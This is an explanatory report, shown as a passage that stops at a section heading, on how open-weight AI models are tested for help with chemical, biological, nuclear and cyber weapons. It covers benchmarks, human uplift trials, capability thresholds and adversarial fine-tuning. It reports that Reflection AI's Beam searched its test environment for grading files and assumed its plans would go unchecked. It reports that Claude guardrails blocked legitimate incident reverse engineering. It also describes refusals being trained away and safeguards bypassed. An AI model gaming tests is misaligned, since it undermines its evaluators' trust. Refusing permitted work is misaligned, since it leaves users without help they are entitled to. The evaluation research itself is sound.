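# Weapons-risk tests for open-weight AI models, and why their results often go unpublished

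## Open-weight models and weapons risks

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer adjusts the weights during training, and what the model can do depends on them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Models offered this way, such as Anthropic's Claude, are called closed. Other developers put the weights online, where anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. These models are called open-weight, but they are not necessarily open-source, a term for software whose source code is public. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released some of the strongest open-weight models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer some.

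Developers often test a model before release for whether it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These tests matter much more for open-weight models because, if they underestimate the risk, the developer can't tighten the safeguards or switch the model off after release, as the developer of a closed model can.

### What changes when the weights are public

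Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can screen requests with automatic filters, ban accounts, fix safeguards that people have found ways around, and withdraw the model altogether. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026, in which Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

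These losses are permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People copy the files, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Releasing a safer version later does not delete the existing copies.

One safeguard, the trained habit of refusing certain requests, is built into the weights, but a user who has the weights can often train it away. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for versions whose refusals someone has removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss alone has hundreds of these versions. These figures count uploads, and a model without refusals is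 dangerous only if it has dangerous capabilities. A test of an open-weight model therefore has to measure what the model can do, rather than what it refuses to do.

Refusals can be weak even in the model as released. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the cyber-misuse safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the company was partly evaluating its own product. However, AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2.

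### What openness offers in return

Open-weight models have considerable benefits, and AISI puts them before the risks in its account. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a narrow task and pay only for computing, and no supplier can change or withdraw the version they use. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

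Publishing a model's weights also lets the wider community inspect it and assess its abilities independently, as Meta argues in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its models. This is an advantage over closed models, whose developers decide who may test them and how.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders has become prominent because of an incident in 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate. According to CBS News, the guardrails on two closed Claude models blocked the reverse engineering this required because they misclassified it as an attack. The company turned instead to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In a letter that July, more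 than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of the attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

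Much of this dispute is about whether attackers or defenders can act faster. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Some evidence from late 2026 supports his view. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. A defender with the same model gains little in that interval, because the fix already exists and the delay is in delivering it. The argument that open models help defenders is also about software, and it carries over poorly to biological and chemical weapons, where a defender who finds a weakness has no patch to send out.

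### Which weapons, and in whose hands

"CBRN" is a broader label than most of the testing behind it. Meta, for instance, lists catastrophic outcomes for chemical and biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of human control over AI, and none specific to nuclear or radiological weapons. It considers both states and non-state actors, and it separates people of low skill from people of high skill. In chemistry and biology it describes three dangers:

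- Small cells of people with low or moderate skill could make known weapons of medium impact. A model would help them with graduate-level science put in terms a non-expert can follow.
- A well-resourced group of skilled people could produce a high-impact agent equal to those already known. Such a group would need doctoral-level knowledge of the particular speciality.
- A group with extensive resources could speed up work on a new biological agent with abilities that no known agent has.

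Meta pairs each weapon with an actor because every outcome on its list must be "net new", meaning that the actor could not achieve it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. A model that explains graduate biology adds little for a state weapons programme, which already employs people with doctorates, but it might add a great deal for a novice. A model's uplift is how much better a person does with it than with other means, and it varies with the person. A test that finds no uplift for experts therefore does not rule out uplift for novices, or vice versa.

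Making a weapon takes more than knowledge, though knowledge is the part on which models have advanced furthest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Someone must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and Meta cautions that the path to a catastrophe involves many elements outside the model.

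In cybersecurity the model can do much more of the work itself, so cost and speed matter more than who the attacker is. The dangers on Meta's list are breaking into organisations with ordinary defences for far less money or time than before, automatically discovering software flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find, and committing fraud on a very large scale.

### Model reports and capability thresholds

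The public learns about a developer's tests mainly through the model report, also called a model card or system card, which is published with the model and describes its abilities and safety tests. Meta calls its current version a "preparedness report" and has committed to publishing one for each frontier model release, open or closed. Meta promises that these reports will cover the risk assessment, the results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It also promises to report how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability and, where possible, how human experts did on the same test. Meta may redact trade secrets and anything the law requires it to withhold, but says it will explain redactions as far as it safely can.

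Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a closed model, includes a table of test scores and a risk rating. Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for the model without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards in place. The lower rating applied only to a chat interface inside Meta's own product. If Meta had published the weights, many of the safeguards behind that rating would have stopped working. The company's policy calls for an updated report when a model moves from closed to open release.

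Ratings like "high" and "moderate" come from capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying the model. A further level, "Critical", covers abilities that would create new routes to severe harm.

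Meta has used three levels since February 2025 but has changed their definitions. The table compares the wording of Meta (2025) with that of the policy that replaced it, which the company announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. A "threat scenario" is a path that Meta thinks could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
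| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it. Continue only if risks are acceptable and safeguards work. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". |
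| Moderate (since 2026 "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift. Release. | No substantial contribution. Deploy. |

The newer "high" rating is considerably more permissive for closed models, which developers can release if they filter requests and monitor accounts. The change may make little difference for open-weight models, because few safeguards still work once the weights are published. A developer that rates an open-weight model "high" has to either find a safeguard that users cannot remove or withhold the weights.

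The levels are not based on an agreed scale. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Under the 2026 policy, two executives assign the level. Özcan and colleagues object that developers decide whether to publish weights on their own judgement alone, without a shared standard. A published rating is therefore a company's conclusion about its own product, and outsiders need the company's evidence to check it.

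### How close open models are to closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous ability is available only in monitored systems before anyone can download it. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues more broadly in *Import AI 465*, an issue of his newsletter, that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose systems a government can reach, and that strong open-weight models make this assumption false.

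Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it identified the strongest open model on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag grew to six months when the open model had to score higher outright. Both figures may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

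AISI has directly measured how well models carry out cyberattacks. It gave them 70 short tasks and also tested them in simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier in the networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

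AISI notes several limits to its estimate. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the estimate probably understates their ability slightly. Its test networks have no active defenders, and AISI considers the comparison on them weaker evidence because it used only a few. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

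Fasano and colleagues found in September that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because it had the same ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

General estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones varied at the end of the year. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months because of tighter American chip controls and new obstacles to training on the outputs of closed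 models. Measured lags range from roughly three to seven months. None of these estimates measures chemistry or biology separately, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

For those fields, the public depends heavily on what developers disclose. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with chemical and biological weapons when it released the model's weights in April 2025, but gave no results. OpenAI published test scores when it released gpt-oss that August.

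## What tests for help with weapons measure

A test may measure whether a model can answer technical questions correctly, whether it will answer dangerous requests, or whether its answers make a user more able to act. The same model can do very differently on each, so a single score can give a misleading picture of how dangerous it is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all three kinds of result for Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the best result of 13 open-weight models and almost twice the human expert baseline of 31%. It refused 64.6% of the biology requests that another test treats as too dangerous to answer. When ten people with no scientific education used a pre-release version to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus, nine of them scored zero.

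Refusals can distort a model's score on a knowledge test. Most of Reflection AI's biology question sets count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a low score could result from missing knowledge or from refusals. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 advanced research questions, Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them excluded. The distortion may be larger in cyber tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for programming, describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss sometimes outlined a solution to a hacking challenge without carrying it out. Meta thinks this may partly explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard challenges.

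Refusal tests show little about what a model knows. BioTIER, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, contains 398 requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. It counts any substantive reply as an answer, even a wrong one. The results also depend heavily on which requests are chosen. Beam declined or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons in Reflection AI's own test, but refused 64.6% of those in BioTIER.

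### Multiple-choice knowledge

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) say in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they made it because developers kept their own tests private, leaving other researchers no way to measure dangerous knowledge or work on removing it. The test has 4,157 questions in the preprint and 3,668 in the conference version (2024), of which 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry.

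A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach people about weapons. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general science and computing at the bottom and instructions for a weapon at the top. The questions come from the middle level, which covers what someone would need to know before the dangerous step, closely related knowledge, and knowledge of the step's components. To choose topics, the researchers first described how an attack might proceed. The biological sequence runs from the idea through design, construction and testing to release, and the cyber sequence from gathering information about a target to acting inside its systems. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

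Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. This makes WMDP suitable for its other purpose, checking whether a technique for deleting knowledge from a model has worked. It is much less suitable for showing whether a recent model is dangerous or safe, because even fairly weak models now score far above the 25% that guessing would give. The questions are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

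Testers can run WMDP so that a model has no chance to refuse. For the chemistry questions, Reflection AI compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as the answer, so the models didn't write anything. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%. From this and an outside assessment, the company concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP can't support that conclusion because it leaves out all sensitive information, so a model that knew much more than the public literature would score no higher for it.

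### Faulty protocols and failed experiments

Laboratory work depends on troubleshooting failed experiments, and several tests try to measure this skill. One is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a collection of practical tasks from biology research. Each question gives the model a published laboratory protocol with a step altered or deleted, along with a description of the disappointing result. The model then chooses the correction from a list. All the models in Meta's comparison did worse than human experts on ProtocolQA.

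OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA to require open-ended answers, which it considered harder and more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites this as a change that can improve a test but that outsiders can follow only if it is well documented. Two developers' ProtocolQA scores may come from quite different tests. BioLP-Bench, a similar test, was open-ended from the start. A model must find the one mistake that would ruin an experiment among other changes that would do no harm.

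The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, but Reflection AI used only the 107 that don't require an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. There are 16 possible selections with four statements and 1,024 with ten, so guessing rarely earns credit.

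The expert baseline looks so low because of this scoring rule. Virologists scored 21.1% on the text questions, but would have scored much higher with marks for partly correct answers. Beam scored 52%, and the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. SecureBio's other tests use the same rule. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 about routine laboratory work. On both, the models scored higher than expert biologists, even though the biologists answered only questions in their own specialities and the models had to answer everything. But these comparisons cover only written questions, and virologists in a laboratory can also look at their cells, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague.

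Meta released Llama 4 without test results but later published some for Llama 4 Maverick, which it used as a comparison when testing Code World Model. The table shows Meta's figures in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the models.

| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | not given | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 78.1 ± 2.3 |
| MBCT | 33 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 32.7 ± 5.8 |
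| HPCT | 31 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 31.2 ± 7.8 |
| VCT, text only | 22 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 23.8 ± 6.2 |
| BioLP-Bench | not given | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 17.7 ± 2.7 |

The tests use different scoring rules, so percentages can't be compared across rows, but the gap between the two models can. That gap varies from test to test. Llama 4 Maverick is clearly ahead on WMDP, but its lead on VCT and HPCT is within the margin of error, and it is slightly behind on BioLP-Bench. A high score for textbook knowledge is a poor guide to how well a model finds a fault in an experiment.

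Meta also has private tests that deal more directly with weapons. Outside experts listed the laboratory work an attacker would need to do to acquire, produce and process an agent. They then wrote questions about "proxy agents", organisms that behave like the dangerous ones but can do less harm. Code World Model got 69.5% right on questions with a single correct answer, but 28.7% on questions that could have several.

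### Plans and designs

Questions with fixed answers can't show whether a model can produce its own plan. On World-Class Biology, the model writes free text, and graders compare it with an expert's list of what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors would spoil it. Beam scored 37.9%, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14%. In Reflection AI's run, three other AI models graded the answers by majority vote.

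SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives a model programming tools and up to two and a half hours to work. One task is to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could reassemble. A program checks each design, and Beam passed in 23 of 28 completed attempts. Another task tests whether a model can get a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening while keeping the original sequence recoverable. Beam averaged 27.9% on this task, or 51.6% when counting only its best attempt for each sequence.

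Each task uses only ten sequences, and nobody orders or assembles any DNA, so a design that passes could still fail in a laboratory. Some models also treated the tasks as exams. Beam searched its working environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, but found none. In the screening task, it often assumed that nobody would test its reconstruction plan, so a plausible one would be enough. This assumption partly explains its low average, so the score is weaker evidence that Beam can't do the task.

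### Trials with people

All the tests described so far measure a model by itself. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish these benchmarks from human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how people perform with a model to how they perform with existing tools such as internet search. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what policies on weapons risk address.

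In Reflection AI's planning trial, twenty people with no scientific background and no education beyond undergraduate level had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and an expert marked the plans on 14 points. The experts who designed the marking scheme left out several key points in case the scheme could help an attacker. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't establish this, because nobody worked without an AI model, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. Ten people per group are also too few. If one novice in four could succeed with a model, everyone in a group of ten would still fail about 6% of the time. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, which matters because an attack may need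 only one capable person.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biosecurity problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities.

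The best evidence on laboratory bench work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

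The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They faced five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. Every organism was a harmless stand-in, and the tasks did not fit together into a usable whole. Participants were told only the goal of each task. They had to find a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

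The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On individual tasks the group with AI usually did somewhat better, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. The AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

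So few people finished that the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, AI may have made no difference or even reduced success, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that it helped. The upper end of the interval makes an average effect much above 2.6 unlikely.

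These results are consistent with modest help from AI, and so is the participants' partial progress. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with AI than without completed the step. Many of the difficulties they describe involved using the models. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, presumably because videos can show sterile technique.

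Zhang's fourfold gain is compatible with the much smaller gain in the laboratory. A novice at a computer can submit much of what the model writes as the answer, so Zhang's result is close to a benchmark score. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the answer. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory, but they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were not especially skilled with AI, and most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the best open-weight models available in late 2026 are probably stronger than any model these participants used. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

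### From a score to a weapon

Beam scored 52% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 21.1% for experts. A reader who concludes from a result like this that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon has to assume all of the following:

1. The model can troubleshoot a real experiment as well as a described one. The writer of a test question has already picked out the relevant details, and the text version of VCT leaves out every question that needs an image. A novice may not know which details matter.
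2. Its skill extends to dangerous pathogens, which VCT largely avoids. Beam's 61% on HPCT is fairly good evidence for this.
3. It can supply a whole plan as well as repair a step. The evidence is mixed. Beam did well on advanced research questions, but its designs in the DNA-screening task were inconsistent.
4. It will answer. This is easy to grant for an open-weight model. Beam answered about a third of BioTIER's dangerous requests as released, and a user can try to remove the remaining refusals.
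5. The novice can ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers. The evidence is mostly against this: models did better without Zhang's novices than with them, and participants in the laboratory trial struggled to get correct DNA sequences out of the models.
6. The novice can do the laboratory work. About one in twenty managed the central tasks with AI help, in a well-stocked laboratory and with harmless organisms.
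7. The novice can obtain the materials, connect the steps, and produce and release enough of the agent. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate, so their trial is no guide here. The screening task in ABC-Bench touches on how someone might obtain DNA, but only on a computer.
8. The novice could not have done it without the model. In the laboratory trial, people with only the internet finished the central tasks about as often as people with AI.

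The evidence supports the assumptions about the model much better than those about the novice. That is a reason to worry less about novices than the headline score suggests, but it offers little reassurance about skilled attackers. A troubleshooting score is better evidence of help for a trained virologist, who can ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and do the lab work. However, the model may not add much to what a virologist already knows.

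A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't troubleshoot a described experiment is unlikely to be much help with a real one, provided the testers made a serious effort to bring out its ability. Developers could once use a low score to clear a model for release, but the strongest open-weight models now score too high for that. All 13 in Reflection AI's comparison scored above the expert figure on HPCT, and the lowest scored 48.3%.

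### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity tests don't need several of those assumptions, because the model can carry out the attack itself and the tester can watch it succeed. The usual method is a capture-the-flag exercise, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a known weakness. The model types commands, reads the results and tries again until it finds the flag or reaches a limit. It can get the flag only by breaking in or cheating, and a program can check that the string matches exactly.

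Testers can safely let a model attempt a cyberattack because the target is their own machine, cut off from the internet. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test with a dangerous pathogen, so biologists use questions, written plans and harmless organisms, and infer from the results how much a model would help with a dangerous one. A cyberattacker also finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. Meta therefore counts a challenge as solved if a model succeeds in any of ten attempts. The same rule would be misleading for laboratory plans, because a novice with ten plans couldn't easily tell which one was good.

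Cyber tests vary widely in how much of an attack they cover. WMDP's cyber questions require no hacking, and Code World Model scored 63.6% on them. It solved ten of the 40 professional competition challenges in Cybench, a public test set. Meta then had it attack ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers, and gave it information about the machines' weaknesses. Whenever the model failed a step, Meta supplied the result and let it continue with the next. It completed 41% of the steps on average but did not take over any of the machines.

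Simulated networks test whether a model can combine skills over a long period, while a flag in a single challenge may show only that it has one of them. The attacker has to explore the network, find a way in, gain more access and move from one machine to the next, and an early mistake can block everything that follows. AISI's 32-step attack is a test of this kind.

Reflection AI tested Beam's cyber skills on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. The challenges were private, so Beam could not have memorised public solutions. Forty test individual skills, and ten require a long attack in several stages. Beam had up to 1,000 commands for each. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but failed the only expert one. All the models tested failed most of the long attacks.

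Reflection AI interprets this as reliable performance on routine attacks, which is generous for 9 out of 14, especially as most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. It also claims that Beam can't carry out a difficult attack from start to finish, but the evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest, because the company ran Beam with general-purpose software not tuned for cybersecurity. It concedes that better software could raise the result materially, but argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too steep for this to change the overall picture. That may be right, but the company would have to test Beam with better software to find out. Meta acknowledges the same weakness in its tests, which gave models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt.

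Even capturing the flag is only a proxy for a real attack. The target in these exercises has a planted or known weakness, and usually nobody is defending it. A company's network has monitoring software, barriers between its systems and staff who respond to intrusions, and Meta says its tests measure none of this. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the target's defenses, which testers can gradually make more realistic. In biology, much of the uncertainty is about what a person can do in a laboratory, and every increase in realism makes the test more dangerous or more expensive.

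### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Published tests rarely measure whether a model is able to help with radiological or nuclear weapons. WMDP has no questions about either, and Meta's report on Code World Model covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Reflection AI included both in its test of refusals, where Beam declined or redirected 87.8% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek V4 Flash 29.9%. These figures measure willingness rather than ability, so DeepSeek V4 Flash could have answered most of the requests with nonsense and received the same score.

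A tester with no access to secrets could still write a useful test by combining textbook material on nuclear physics, reactor engineering, radiation protection and the history of weapons programmes into harmless questions, much as WMDP does for biology. More of the relevant knowledge is public for radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources and publish a good deal about handling them safely.

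Nuclear weapons design is different, because governments keep many of the decisive details secret, in the United States under a special law. Testers who lack these details can't write the hardest questions or tell whether a model's confident answer about a design is correct, and only a correct answer would be alarming. Government experts with security clearance can do both, but they would confirm the secret if they publicly marked an answer as correct. They could also check whether a model combines unclassified facts into something that should be classified, which a test made only of public questions would miss.

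A nuclear weapon also needs fissile material, which is very hard to get, so knowledge matters less than it does for biological weapons. That may be a good reason for developers to test biology first. However, a refusal score does not measure nuclear ability, and a developer that reports "CBRN testing" may have measured only what its model can do in chemistry and biology.

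## Testing what an altered model could do

Most published scores come from testing a model as its developer released it. These scores can be badly misleading for an open-weight model, because once someone has retrained it, the model may correctly answer questions it had failed only by refusing.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, on long written questions about making a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20% on these questions. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. The researchers then trained a copy further so that it no longer refused and was better at biology, and this copy scored higher than the experts.

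In adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI's papers call malicious fine-tuning, the tester retrains a copy of the model as a hostile user might, tests the copy and keeps it private. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open-weight models mostly estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

### Choosing the adversary

These tests estimate a model's worst-case capability, the most dangerous ability a hostile user could get from it by altering it. The estimate depends on the user's skill, data and money. Someone with unlimited resources could train a new model and would not need the released one, so the tester has to set limits on the user's resources before starting.

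The adversary's skill determines which methods the tester should try, and the budget determines how long the training can last. Data can limit the adversary more than either, because specialist material may be secret or expensive to produce, but for some models it is easy to get. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that adversaries can fine-tune models for biological data on public datasets. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used adversarial fine-tuning to test the safeguards of a model trained on genetic sequences.

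In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) complains that developers often leave these assumptions vague or unstated. He proposes that they describe the adversary by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would do this before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. A developer that chose the adversary afterwards could pick one too weak to get anything dangerous out of the model.

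Meta tested Code World Model without adversarial fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason for leaving it out, because the person who alters a model need not be the one who misuses it. One expert can upload an altered copy for thousands of novices to download, and people already share models this way after removing their refusals.

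*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, also warns that altered copies can spread. It argues that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups could fine-tune and run them. Those requirements offer little protection with gpt-oss, because even the larger of its two versions fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

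### How OpenAI altered gpt-oss

OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The researchers assumed an adversary who knows machine learning well, has good tools for further training, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

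The last assumption depends more on an adversary's skill than on its money. Training gpt-oss-120b, the version in the study, took 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 chip-hours. If each costs $2, the total is about $4 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The adversary would still need the expertise to use that money.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI used the internal tools it uses to train its own reasoning models, which are probably better than what most attackers have. Further training removed almost all refusals, and the model could keep its general abilities. The researchers also trained one copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology, and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology copy on web searching and specialist material, including faulty laboratory protocols, and the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

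For comparison, the researchers also tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without its usual refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, so if the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

### Results in biology

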